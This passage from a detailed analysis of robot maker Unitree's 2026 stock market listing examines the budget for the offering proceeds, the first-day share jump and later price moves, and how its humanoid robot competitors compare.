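| Computing power, materials and other research costs | 899 | 160 | 166 | – | 1,225 |
| Reserve and working capital | – | – | – | 106 | 106 |
| **Total** | **2,022** | **1,110** | **445** | **624** | **4,202** |

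The three research projects are to last three years and the factory project two.

The model project covers both the "brain" and motion control. Unitree wants to build a large set of real-world recordings, develop cheaper equipment for remote operation and label the data automatically. It plans to use simulations and generated data to cover difficult situations that rarely occur in the recordings. It also plans a single system for preparing data, training models and testing them, so that it can use each failure to improve training more quickly.

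This is a large change for Unitree. The project sets aside about 240 million yuan a year for researchers and engineers, more than the 159 million yuan in cash that Unitree paid to and on behalf of all its employees in 2025.

Unitree assigns 1.11 billion yuan to the second project, research on robot bodies, but 59% of that is for buying and fitting out a 74,069-square-metre research centre that all three research projects will share. The other 455 million yuan will go to lighter structures, better cooling, and motors and gears that deliver more power for their weight.

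The new-product budget pays for designing and testing more robots, including versions for other uses. The last project would give Unitree its own 78,690-square-metre factory, with assembly lines and an automated warehouse. The company now rents all its production space. Both buildings are to be in Hangzhou's Binjiang district, where Unitree has its headquarters, and a district office has promised to secure the space.

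The March draft of the prospectus also included a new headquarters. Unitree later decided to pay for that itself and use the offering only for the four research and manufacturing projects, 陈 (2026) reports in *宇树科技冲A前夕*, an article for the Chinese news site 环球网.

The budget for AI models is 34% of the 5.917 billion yuan that Unitree received from the offering after costs. 金融界 writes that nearly half of the money will go to the models, which matches their 48% share of the original plan, but Unitree raised much more than it had planned for.

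Under the prospectus, if the listing had raised too little for the planned projects, the board would have decided which came first and Unitree would have paid the difference itself. The chapter on the use of the money has no such rule for a surplus, although the company ended up with one of 1.715 billion yuan. It does mention an internal policy on how Unitree must store, use and monitor the proceeds, and on changes of purpose. The published budgets therefore don't show what more than a quarter of the money will pay for.

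Unitree may also use part of the proceeds to repay itself for project costs it paid before the listing, so some of the new money could go toward work it has already done.

### What the higher research spending has produced so far

Unitree's research spending almost tripled in the first nine months of 2026. In that period it released VLA-0, the remote-operation dataset, OminiA, the sparring model and WLA-1.0, and tested an AI model in its own factory. Work on VLA-0 must have started in 2025, so the 2026 budget did not fund all of this work.

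WLA-1.0 looks like a substantial step up from VLA-0. In eight months, the number of tasks rose from 12 to 64 and the robot data from 340 to 2,500 hours, although a longer list of tasks is little evidence of how well the robots handle each one. Wang also said at the conference that Unitree was working on a development loop in which AI tests a robot's control code and scores the results, with human help.

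Some of the spending went into hardware. On 14 September 2026, four days after announcing WLA-1.0, Unitree launched the G1+, which costs 95,000 yuan (about $14,000) including tax. It has a movable neck, better cameras and more microphones. Its shoulder and waist motors have more than twice the peak torque (turning force) of the previous ones and give off about 70% less heat. These changes should help with handling objects, since the robot can look at its hands and hold heavier things for longer. Unitree announced six upgrades, all to the hardware, and did not mention WLA-1.0 in the launch.

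Unitree has so far used the money to produce models that researchers can use and demonstrations for customers. It has not yet reported significant sales of robots that use these models to do useful household or factory work.

Unitree's budgets imply that its research spending will keep rising. The three research projects will cost about 970 million yuan a year, including equipment but not buildings. In the third quarter of 2026, Unitree was spending on research at an annual rate of about 510 million yuan.

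### When does Wang expect the breakthrough?

Wang's public statements have become more cautious about timing, though he has remained optimistic about the technology.

| Date | Occasion | What Wang said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | State television, after the meeting with President Xi | Robots were developing "at an incredibly fast pace, surpassing my expectations" |
| August 2025 | World Robot Conference | The breakthrough would come within five years at the latest |
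| May 2026 | Letter to investors in the prospectus | The world was on the eve of breakthroughs in AI and embodied AI |
| 20 August 2026 | World Robot Conference | "2 to 3 years at the fastest"; otherwise "5 or even 10 years at the slowest" |

The August statements are about what Wang calls the "ChatGPT moment" of robotics. In 2026 he defined it as the point when a robot can be put in a home or another place it has never seen and do about 80% of the tasks people give it by voice or text. This test is demanding, and outsiders could check whether a robot passes. WLA-1.0's 64 tasks fall far short of it because Unitree trained the model for them.

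Quiroz-Gutierrez sees a shift between Wang's two conference speeches, and the dates support this. In August 2025, Wang forecast that the breakthrough would come by August 2030. A year later, he put it in 2028 or 2029 in the fast case, which fits his earlier forecast, and between 2031 and 2036 in the slow case. He seems to have become less certain, mainly about how long it could take if things go badly.

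The timing of the more cautious forecast looks suspicious because it came one day after the shares began trading, while the letter about the eve of a breakthrough was in the prospectus used to sell them. But Unitree also warned investors at length elsewhere in the prospectus that the technology might not advance as hoped.

Such forecasts are little more than informed guesses, even from someone who knows the robots as well as Wang does, but they matter for the budget. If the three-year model project began at the listing, it would end in August 2029, at about the time of his fast case. In his slow case, Unitree would have to fund another two to seven years of research. At the project's average cost of about 674 million yuan a year, the surplus from the offering would cover two and a half of those years.

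## Why did the shares multiply on the first day, and what happened next?

Unitree's shares opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August 2026, 629% above the offer price of 150.80 yuan, and closed at 845 yuan, 460% above the offer price. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026), investors traded 23.16 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) of the shares that day, almost four times what Unitree had raised in the offering. As of 1 December, the shares had never traded above their opening price.

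Reports of the debut give different gains mainly because they were published at different times. Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026) came out at 10:23 a.m. and calls the 629% rise the largest first-day gain of the year. In the early afternoon, ABC News gave the same figure as the shares' peak gain. Caixin's ranking may not hold for closing prices. The memory chip maker CXMT was up more than 471% at one point during its debut in July.

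Reported valuations differ for the same reason. Unitree's market capitalisation was 444.9 billion yuan at the opening price and 341.8 billion yuan (about $50.7 billion) at the close. The 460% gain is based on the closing price, so any report that pairs it with a valuation well above 342 billion yuan is using a valuation from earlier in the day.

### How much of the jump was normal for China?

Large first-day gains are common in China. New listings in 2026 had risen by an average of 279% on their first day, according to Dao Insights' *Unitree shares soar 460% on Shanghai debut*. If Unitree had merely matched that average, its shares would have closed at about 572 yuan. The rise to 845 yuan therefore splits into two factors:

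5.60 (Unitree) = 3.79 (average new listing) × 1.48 (the rest)

The average gain accounts for 421 of the 694 yuan that the shares added, or about 61%. The other 39% needs an explanation specific to Unitree, or at least to robot makers. The split is rough, because gains can differ widely between listings and other popular technology companies presumably raised the average.

The part of the gain specific to Unitree did not last long. On 2 September, the eleventh trading day, the shares fell below 550 yuan, less than they would have reached on the first afternoon if they had risen as much as an average new listing.

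### Rules that held the offer price down

The part of the gain that wasn't specific to Unitree most likely came from the pricing rules, which rewarded funds for bidding what they expected others to bid. The highest bid was 154.88 yuan a share, and two weeks later buyers paid 1,100 yuan.

Professional investors are unlikely to have believed that 152 yuan was the most the shares would sell for. On the morning of the debut, China Daily's *Unitree raises hopes of mega market debut* (2026) reported that some institutions were predicting a potentially explosive jump.

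Unitree priced its shares slightly below the ceiling of 152.15 yuan, but this barely affected the first-day gain, which would still have been 455% at the ceiling. The offer price was low only relative to what people would pay once trading began. It valued Unitree at 219 times its 2025 profit, compared with an average of about 39 times for China's general equipment makers.

### Few shares for sale, and most of them sold at once

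Only 30.1 million shares, or 7.44% of the company, could trade on the first day. With so few available, the most optimistic buyers could set the price for all 404 million. Investors who thought the shares were worth 300 yuan could do little to lower the price unless they already owned some to sell.

Gasgoo reports a first-day turnover rate of 85.28%, meaning that about 25.7 million of the tradable shares changed hands. Buyers paid an average of roughly 903 yuan per share. Investors on the mainland exchanges cannot sell ordinary shares on the day they buy them, so almost all of the sellers must have received their shares in the offering.

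Retail investors held only 9.7 million of those shares. Even if they sold every share, institutions must have sold at least about 16 million, or 78% of what they were allowed to sell. These institutions, which had each filed a research report and a valuation two weeks earlier, sold at around six times the offer price.

The small float therefore explains well how 23 billion yuan of trading could value Unitree at 342 billion. It explains the high price less well, because the float was just as small in October, when the shares cost less than half as much. CXMT's debut also suggests that shares can rise this much without a tiny offering. Applicants in CXMT's share lottery were about 26 times as likely to succeed as Unitree's, and CXMT's shares still rose more than fivefold.

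### What the lottery and the missing price limit added

The lottery left millions of people without shares, and some of them presumably still wanted to buy when trading began. If one in 200 of the 9.78 million accounts had bought 500 shares on the first day, they would have bought 24.5 million shares, nearly the whole day's volume. The real proportion is unknown, and many applicants had entered the lottery only because it was free.

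At the opening price, each lot of 500 shares was worth 474,600 yuan more than lottery winners had paid, as Liu and Zhang report, and at the close it was worth 347,100 yuan more. Ma (2026), in *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week*, calls the gain at the opening a record among offerings under China's registration system. But the lottery mostly affected who received this profit rather than how far the price rose, because it covered less than a quarter of the offering and winners who sold at once added to the supply.

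The STAR Market also sets no daily price limit for a share's first five trading days, after which the price can rise or fall by at most 20% a day. If the 20% limit had applied from the start, the shares would have needed at least ten trading days to rise from 150.80 to 845 yuan. The lack of a limit explains how fast the price rose, but not why buyers were willing to pay 845 yuan. A slower climb might have given some buyers time to reconsider, although a run of maximum daily rises can also attract more buyers.

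### Enthusiasm for robots

Robot shares were already rising before Unitree's debut. On 18 August, Swancor, a materials maker that had expanded into humanoid robots, gained 10.26% and the robot component maker Leaderdrive gained about 5%, while the wider market was under pressure. China Daily describes investors as already placing their bets.

Chen Jing, a vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Liu and Zhang that scarcity and market sentiment had produced a "frenzied influx of capital". The shares were scarce both because the float was small and because Unitree was the only humanoid robot maker listed on the mainland exchanges. Shares of parts suppliers gave investors only indirect exposure.

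Investor enthusiasm is the most likely explanation for the extra factor of 1.48, but its effect is impossible to measure separately from that of the float, because the same demand raises the price much more when few shares are available to trade. Unitree's shares later often rose and fell with the rest of the sector, which supports enthusiasm as an explanation.

### Underpriced before trading, or overpriced after it?

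A first-day gain can mean that the company sold its shares too cheaply, that first-day buyers paid too much, or both. Economists studying earlier Chinese listings have reached different answers for different periods.

Tian (2011), in *Regulatory Underpricing*, studied 1,377 companies that listed between 1992 and 2004. Their average first-day gain was 247%, close to the 2026 figure. Tian built a model of supply and demand for new shares and tested it on these listings. He attributed the gains mainly to government rules on offer prices and government control over how many shares came to market.

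In *IPO Initial Returns in China* (2014), Song, Tan and Yi studied 948 listings from 2006 to 2011, which gained 66% on average. Using estimates of what each company was worth, they attributed 14 to 22 percentage points of that gain to low offer prices and 44 to 53 points, at least two-thirds of the total, to buyers paying too much once trading began.

If the same proportions applied to Unitree, a fair price on the first day would have been about 300 to 380 yuan. This estimate is very rough, because both studies cover years before the STAR Market opened, under different pricing rules, and a fast-growing robot maker is much harder to value than most of the companies in them. But both explanations probably apply to Unitree. Even at their lowest point in October, the shares cost 2.7 times the offer price, which suggests that the offering was underpriced. By then they had also fallen by more than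 half from their first-day close, which suggests that many first-day buyers overpaid.

### What the low offer price cost Unitree

At the first day's closing price, the 40.45 million new shares were worth 28.1 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) more than investors had paid for them. Unitree could also have raised the same 6.099 billion yuan by selling far fewer shares:

| Price per share, yuan | Gap to the offer price, all new shares (billion yuan) | Shares needed to raise 6.099 billion yuan (million) |
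|---|---|---|
| 845 (first close) | 28.1 | 7.2 |
| 572 (average first-day gain) | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| 404.03 (October low) | 10.2 | 15.1 |

The earlier owners bore the cost, as their combined stake shrank from 100% to 90%. If Unitree had sold 7.2 million shares at 845 yuan each, they would have kept 98%, and Wang would directly own about 23.3% of the company instead of 21.4%.

This comparison greatly overstates what Unitree could have obtained. Unitree could not have sold only 7.2 million shares, because it had to offer at least 10% of its share capital, counting the new shares. And 845 yuan was the price when only 30 million shares could trade. Selling all 40 million at that price would have required 34 billion yuan from investors, and many first-day buyers at such prices were probably hoping to resell soon.

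Some of the 28 billion yuan also went to people Unitree wanted to reward or attract. The two staff plans in the strategic placement had a paper gain of about 1.25 billion yuan at the first close. Tencent and CITIC's investment arm already owned shares, and they recovered part of their loss from dilution by buying new ones.

Still, first-day buyers spent 23 billion yuan on fewer shares than Unitree had sold for 6 billion. An offer price of 300 yuan would have doubled the proceeds and, judging by every price since, still left the investors with a profit. But the bidding rules gave institutions no reason to bid that much.

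### From 845 yuan to 404

The table gives the main points in the share price up to 1 December.

| Date in 2026 | Price, yuan | Market capitalisation (billion yuan) | Above offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 | 444.9 | 629% |
| 19 August, close | 845 | 341.8 | 460% |
| 20 August, close | 687 | 277.9 | 356% |
| 26 August, close | 591.53 | 239.3 | 292% |
| 15 October, low | 404.03 | 163.4 | 168% |
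| 19 October, close | 495.92 | 200.6 | 229% |
| 10 November, high | 809 | 327.2 | 436% |
| 10 November, close | 761.01 | 307.8 | 405% |
| 23 November, close | 708 | 286.4 | 369% |
| 1 December, midday | 747.12 | 302.2 | 395% |

Unitree's shares fell 18.7% on their second day of trading. Wang said that day that robotics might need another ten years for its breakthrough, which may have added to the decline, but the shares could easily have fallen after such a debut without any particular news. The average first-day buyer was down 6% by the first close and 24% by the second.

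The shares closed at 603.08 yuan on 24 August. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap* (2026) measures that nearly $15 billion loss from the first day's close. Dina (2026), in *China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%*, gives a loss of $30 billion a day later, at almost the same share price, because he measures from the opening peak. He also cites a Reuters report that the slump was raising fears of a bubble in China. The analysts in Ma's article were calmer, describing the fall as a return to a level that Unitree's business and the humanoid market could support.

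The shares fell to a low of 404.03 yuan on 15 October, which no single event explains. By then investors knew that Unitree's adjusted profit had fallen by 19% in the first half of the year. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences said that the market had priced in future growth too early and that the price swings did not reflect a basic change in the industry's prospects (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan*).

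### Doubling in 18 trading days

The shares recovered just as abruptly. They rose 16.15% on 19 October, their largest daily gain since the debut, and reached 549.44 yuan the next morning. By then they had risen more than 35% in three trading days, according to 每日经济新闻's *A股人形机器人概念股持续爆发，宇树科技3个交易日大涨35%* (2026). Other humanoid robot stocks were rising too. China had approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots, but these do not take effect until April 2027 and seem a minor reason for Unitree's rise.

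The rally continued after the third-quarter results of 28 October, which showed lower adjusted profit. On 2 November, the shares fell by more than 12% and then recovered to trade 6.64% up, at 690 yuan. The swing was at least 120 yuan a share, or about 49 billion yuan of market capitalisation. 中金在线's *宇树科技午后持续拉升涨超6%，此前一度跌超12%* (2026) links the recovery to an event at which AgiBot, a competitor, announced commercial progress. If this explanation is right, investors treated a competitor's progress as good news for Unitree.

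A week later the shares climbed again, by more than 15% at one point on 9 November. 胡 (2026), in *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元*, mentions two developments:

- Apple researchers had tested HALO, a system that lets a humanoid act on its own, on Unitree's G1. The robot succeeded in 91% of 360 single-task tests in six places that the researchers had not mapped beforehand.
- Unitree and two companies from the oil group CNPC had agreed to set up a joint venture for industrial robots, together with a Beijing technology company.

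On 10 November the shares touched 809 yuan, just over twice their October low. Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026) adds a partnership with Lightwheel AI and a new subsidiary in Tianjin to the reasons for the rise. 胡 also points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, which completed 64.9% of the tasks in a test with a simulated two-armed robot and beat GPT-6 Astra. A better general model could make Unitree's robots more useful, but it would do the same for competitors' robots.

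HALO is a good result for the G1 as a research robot, but the success rate fell to 70% when the researchers combined several tasks, and to 50% when the robot had to duck past an obstacle, walk to a target and push a box in sequence. The timing also doesn't fit the share price well, because Apple's team published the paper on 4 November, three trading days before the jump. The joint venture is more directly connected to future sales, although 胡's report gives no order or revenue figures for it.

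During the morning of 10 November, Unitree had the third-highest share price on the mainland exchanges, after the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai and the chip designer Cambricon. This ranking matters little to investors, because splitting each Unitree share into ten would move the company far down the list without reducing its value.

### Up 20% with the market, down 8% on export controls

The shares then lost more than a fifth of their value, falling to about 590 yuan by 20 November during a sell-off in Chinese stocks. On Monday 23 November they rose by the maximum 20%, to 708 yuan. *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (Zhang, 2026) reports that two government announcements supported the shares.

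Securities regulators had said on Sunday that they would lower the minimum margin requirement, the deposit investors need to borrow money for shares, from 100% to 80% of the loan. An investor who deposits 100,000 yuan can therefore borrow 125,000 yuan, up from 100,000. On Monday, four government departments published a plan that encourages the use of service robots in elderly care. The margin change is a likelier cause of a 20% rise in one day because it lets people borrow more to buy shares, while the elderly-care plan could eventually create demand for humanoids. Shares in other robot companies also rose by their daily limits, and the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Zhang that short-term speculation was partly responsible.

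The new margin rule took effect on 30 November. That morning Unitree reached its highest price since the rebound began, at one point nearly 10% up on the day. News about other companies included a new humanoid from UBTech, Samsung's plan to show its first one in January, and a report that Tesla wanted to buy a German machine-tool maker to supply parts for its robots. By 13:37 Unitree's shares had fallen to 0.03 yuan above the previous close, before recovering to 818.25 yuan, according to 东方财富网's *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026).

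China announced export controls on some legged robots the same day. On 1 December the shares fell by as much as 9.2%, and at midday they were down 7.87% at 747.12 yuan. In *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？*, 林 (2026) links the fall to the controls and notes that Unitree earned more than 40% of its main revenue abroad in 2025. The company said it was still assessing the effect.

This trigger is more plausible than most of the others because it concerns Unitree's own products and came shortly before the shares opened more than 5% lower. But Stan (2026) explains in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* that the hardware rules largely exclude two-legged robots. Those rules therefore affect Unitree's larger robot dogs more than its humanoids, though the software and technology rules apply to all legged robots.

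At 747.12 yuan, the shares were still worth almost five times what investors had paid in the offering. The average first-day buyer was down 17%, and the price had never returned during the rebound to the roughly 903 yuan that buyer had paid. Humanoid robot stocks fell again on 3 December.

### When the selling bans end

The supply of shares has barely changed since the debut, and it will stay small until August 2027.

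| Ban ends | Shares that become tradable | Compared with the first-day float |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 2.27 million held by institutions | 8% |
| August 2027 | 5.00 million from the strategic placement, plus earlier owners' shares under a 12-month ban | 17%, plus the earlier owners' shares |
| June 2028 | 0.90 million that Tencent bought in the offering | 3% |
| August 2028 | 0.81 million held by CITIC's investment arm | 3% |
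| August 2029 | 1.38 million held by DeepSeek and the second staff plan, plus earlier owners' shares under a 36-month ban | 5%, plus the earlier owners' shares |

The earlier owners matter most. Excluding Wang and the older employee plan, they held shares worth 177 billion yuan at the midday price on 1 December. Selling a tenth of those shares would put almost as many on the market as changed hands on the first day.

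Many of the earlier owners could sell at a much lower price and still make a large profit. Even at the October low, Unitree was worth more than 50 times as much as when Meituan invested in January 2024. Investors know in advance when these owners will be free to sell, so the price may start to fall well before August 2027. But those who expect a fall and own no shares have few ways to bet on it, which could keep the price high until the earlier owners can sell.

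## Who competes with Unitree, and what has the listing changed for them?

Unitree probably shipped more humanoids than any other company in 2025, though only by a few hundred. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, moved well ahead. No other maker ships nearly as many as these two, but several have got further than Unitree in putting robots to work in factories and warehouses.

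### Was Unitree first in 2025?

Three market research firms, Omdia, IDC and Counterpoint, put AgiBot first for 2025. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported Omdia's figures (CGTN, 2026) and IDC's (CGTN, 2026) in separate articles, and Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported Counterpoint's market shares.

| Humanoids in 2025 | World total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, January 2026 | About 13,000 | Over 5,100 | 4,200 |
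| Counterpoint | About 16,000 | 31% (about 5,000) | 27% (about 4,300) |
| IDC | About 18,000 | About 5,200 | Second place |
| Unitree's own count | – | – | 5,511 |

On the day IDC published its ranking, Unitree announced that it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids. The company's figure is the better evidence, because its audited 2025 revenue includes sales of 5,215 humanoids. Omdia's first estimate was therefore almost certainly too low. Omdia seems to have corrected it, since the figures Fortune (2026) published in June were above 5,000 for both companies.

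In its May prospectus, Unitree claims first place only for "pure" humanoids, which excludes the two-armed wheeled robots that AgiBot also sells. The exclusion doesn't change the 2025 ranking, because Unitree's 5,511 is more than the estimates for all of AgiBot's models combined. But a lead of about 300 robots is small when an outside estimate of Unitree's shipments could be wrong by 1,300, and the estimates for AgiBot may be just as far off.

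*China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites a March report that put China's 2025 shipments at about 14,400, or 84.7% of the world total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide. Unitree's 5,511 shipments would be 32.4% of that. This matches the market share quoted with Unitree's claim, though that share may have come from another source. Unitree's share would be 31% using IDC's total and 34% using Counterpoint's, so "about a third" is a fair description.

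UBTech also claims first place, but for full-size humanoids. It counts only robots taller than 160 centimetres that are neither toys nor remote-controlled, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. This excludes Unitree's best-selling G1, which is 132 centimetres tall. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and earned 820 million yuan from them and related services, almost as much as the 868 million yuan Unitree earned from nearly five times as many humanoids.

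### AgiBot's lead in 2026

Sources disagree even on how many humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. The table combines figures from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, Counterpoint Research (2026), Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and 廖's article.

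| Humanoids, January to June 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | 8,400 (44%) | 5,900 (31%) |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 worldwide | 9,700 (43%) | Over 7,000 (31%) |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | Over 8,600 (35%) | – |
| Chinese application alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers | – | – |
| Chinese industry group | Over 40,000 from Chinese makers | – | – |

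The highest count is more than double the lowest. 廖 notes that the industry group did not disclose its method, so readers cannot tell which robots account for the difference. The group may have included small or wheeled models that other counts leave out, or robots that had left the factory but not reached a customer.

Counting wheeled robots could affect the ranking more in 2026 than it did in 2025. Counterpoint's total includes AgiBot's G series, which has a wheeled base. Under Unitree's narrower definition, which excludes wheeled robots, Unitree would match AgiBot if a little under 30% of AgiBot's shipments were wheeled. This is possible, since Counterpoint describes AgiBot's three product lines as developing in a balanced way, although the small two-legged X series seems to sell best.

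The next three makers in Counterpoint's ranking are all Chinese and far behind: Galbot with just over 1,100 robots, UBTech with about 1,000 and Leju with 650. Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of demand. But Unitree earned over 40% of its 2025 revenue abroad, so it probably depends less on the home market than most of its Chinese rivals.

### The Chinese rivals

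Unitree's prospectus compares its adjusted profit with that of several competitors. AgiBot is not among them.

| Adjusted net profit, million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Robots sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | −18 | 78 | 591 | 5,632 humanoids and 33,294 quadrupeds, 2023–2025 |
| Deep Robotics | −29 | −24 | 15 | 4 humanoids and 4,195 quadrupeds, 2023–2025 |
| Leju | −49 | −64 | −78 | 910 humanoids, 2023–2025 |
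| UBTech | −1,210 | −1,093 | −715 | 1,079 full-size humanoids, 2025 |

**AgiBot** sells a broader mix of robots than Unitree: full-size and half-size humanoids, wheeled robots and quadrupeds. It also runs rental and data businesses and develops its own AI models. It aims for more than 10 billion yuan of revenue by 2027.

AgiBot's most important lead over Unitree is in factories. Its wheeled G2 robots test the sound, screens and radio emissions of tablets on the production line at electronics manufacturer Longcheer's plant in Nanchang. According to Gasgoo, they work independently and keep up with the line. Counterpoint also reports a group of G2s at the car parts maker Joyson Electronics. Unitree, by comparison, has reported testing an AI model in its own factory. Neither Gasgoo nor Counterpoint says how many robots are on these lines or how often they fail, so the size of AgiBot's lead is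 unclear.

Much of AgiBot's business resembles Unitree's, though. More than 300 of its robots perform and guide visitors at a Chimelong theme park in Hengqin. Its X2 is popular with Chinese rental firms, so AgiBot would also suffer if the rental boom ended.

**UBTech** concentrates on large humanoids for car and electronics factories. Its full-size robots brought in an average of 760,000 yuan each in 2025, including services, more than four times Unitree's average. The company still lost money, though its loss has shrunk by 41% since 2023. By the end of 2025 it could build more than 6,000 humanoids a year. It has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S, its factory robot, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids in the first half, so it needs to deliver far more in the second half to meet that target.

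**Deep Robotics**, also from Hangzhou, is Unitree's closest rival in robot dogs and made its first adjusted profit in 2025. It sells fewer, more expensive machines, mainly for inspecting power equipment and for emergency services. Its total revenue for 2023 to 2025 works out to about 117,000 yuan per robot sold, compared with about 31,000 yuan for a Unitree quadruped. Its average price is somewhat lower than that because the revenue includes parts.

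**Leju** has placed its Kuavo humanoids in several training centres, where they produce data for AI models. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, but its loss grew as well.

According to 陈, AgiBot, JD.com and the sensor company PaXini also moved faster than Unitree in collecting data. JD.com was Unitree's second-largest customer in 2025, so Unitree's biggest customers could become competitors, at least in the software that makes a robot useful.

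Factories remain a small part of the market for all humanoid makers. Counterpoint estimates that manufacturing received 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Shows, research and data collection accounted for more than 60%. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a share above 70% for "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category presumably includes robots that perform for money.

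### Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics

The American companies ship far fewer robots. Unitree estimates that Figure and Agility Robotics each shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025, but notes that neither company has confirmed the number. Omdia gives a range of 150 to 500 each for a group that includes those two companies and Tesla.

Agility has a head start in paid warehouse work. Its Digit robot moves goods for the logistics company GXO at a site near Atlanta, under a 2024 contract in which GXO pays for the robot as a service. Figure tested its second humanoid model in a car factory the same year. These deployments are small, but they are closer than most of Unitree's sales to the work investors hope humanoids will do.

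Tesla does not yet sell its Optimus humanoid and uses it mainly for internal development. In its prospectus, Unitree warns that Tesla has announced small-batch trial production of the third-generation Optimus and will compete directly with Unitree once mass production begins. It cites Tesla's factories, supply chain and AI technology as strengths.

陈 adds that, according to Unitree, Tesla plans capacity for 1 million robots a year. The prospectus's warning about Tesla doesn't include that figure, so it is safer to attribute it to 陈's article. GGII, a Chinese research firm, expects worldwide sales of 606,000 humanoids in 2030, which is fewer than Tesla alone would be able to make in a year. The planned capacity is a better indication of Tesla's ambition than of its likely output in the next few years. Elon Musk said on 18 November that Optimus might be able to do household chores within 12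 to 18 months, Zhang reports.

### How far have prices fallen?

According to 陈, the price of a complete humanoid fell in 2025 from several hundred thousand yuan to less than 10,000. The lower figure applies to the cheapest models, since Unitree's average price was still 166,000 yuan that year. Unitree attributes the industry's falling prices to makers competing for market share.

The shipment estimates suggest that Unitree's average humanoid price dropped sharply in 2026. At the 2025 average, shipments of 5,900 or 7,000 humanoids in the first half would have brought in 982 million or 1,165 million yuan, respectively. Unitree's total revenue for those months, including robot dogs and components, was 1,152 million yuan. Some of the humanoids may not have counted as sold by the end of June, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The R1's starting price is little more than a third of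 the G1's, so a shift toward the R1 could have greatly lowered the average even without further price cuts.

Cheap robots put pressure on rivals that buy their motors and gears from suppliers, because those rivals have less room to cut prices. But carmakers and electronics companies are also entering the market, and they already know how to buy parts cheaply and build in large numbers, so Unitree's cost advantage will be harder to defend against them than against start-ups.

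### Other listings, most of them planned before Unitree's debut

A Reuters article carried by The Standard (2026) in August describes Unitree as leading several Chinese robotics companies toward the stock market, but the dates show that this trend began before Unitree's debut.

| Company | Exchange | Step | Before Unitree's debut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech | Hong Kong | Listed in December 2023 | Yes |
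| Leju | ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for growth companies | Applied in May 2026 | Yes |
| Agility | Nasdaq | Agreed a merger in June 2026, began trading on 5 November | Agreed before, completed after |
| AgiBot | Hong Kong | Began preparing in July 2026 | Yes |

Deep Robotics was also an early mover, since Unitree's May prospectus already describes it as planning to list on the mainland.

Agility went public by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a shell company that raises money on the stock market to merge with a private business. The deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion, not counting the new money from the deal, which is a little over a quarter of Unitree's value at its offer price. The two companies signed the deal on 24 June, eight weeks before Unitree's shares began trading, so Unitree's first-day jump cannot have influenced Agility's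 valuation.

Unitree's listing may have made the merger with Churchill easier to complete. Churchill's shares rose in the week of Unitree's debut, according to Wessling, and its shareholders approved the deal on 2 November. Wessling also notes that many robotics companies that listed through SPACs in 2021 have struggled financially since. As of August, neither Figure nor Hyundai-owned Boston Dynamics had disclosed plans to list.

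Before Unitree's debut, its application could also have encouraged other companies to seek listings. The Shanghai exchange accepted the application in March, two months before Leju applied in Shenzhen. Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026) reports that shares in companies linked to humanoid robots jumped on 26 May, after the exchange set a date for Unitree's review, with Swancor up 18%. Companies preparing to list could see from this that investors wanted robot shares.

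The clearest change for competitors is that Unitree now has far more money. Its 7.35 billion yuan of cash at the end of September was about ten times UBTech's adjusted loss for 2025. Unitree can afford a long price war or several years of heavy research spending, while Leju must keep finding investors to cover its losses. But rivals can now study Unitree's quarterly accounts and cite its public valuation when they raise money.

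With more listings, Unitree would also no longer be the only humanoid maker on the mainland exchanges. If Leju's application succeeds, investors who bought Unitree partly because they had no alternative could buy Leju instead.

### Beijing wants a robot industry, but not 150 copies of it

China's government supports humanoid robots as a strategic industry. State media group robotics with AI and innovative medicine as the "new new three" sectors, a term used in Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). In its 2026 work report, the government names embodied AI among the industries of the future and promises a way to share the risks of investing in them. The Communist Party also includes embodied AI in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

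Recent measures are more practical. In June 2026 several ministries began a programme to train humanoids in real workplaces, according to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026). The same month, a state insurer covered an AgiBot export project. November's elderly-care plan could create demand for machines that can't yet compete with factory workers.

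Unitree's shareholders also include two state-backed funds. Before the offering, the Beijing Robotics Industry Development Fund held 3.83% of the company and the China Internet Investment Fund held 2.11%, according to The Standard.

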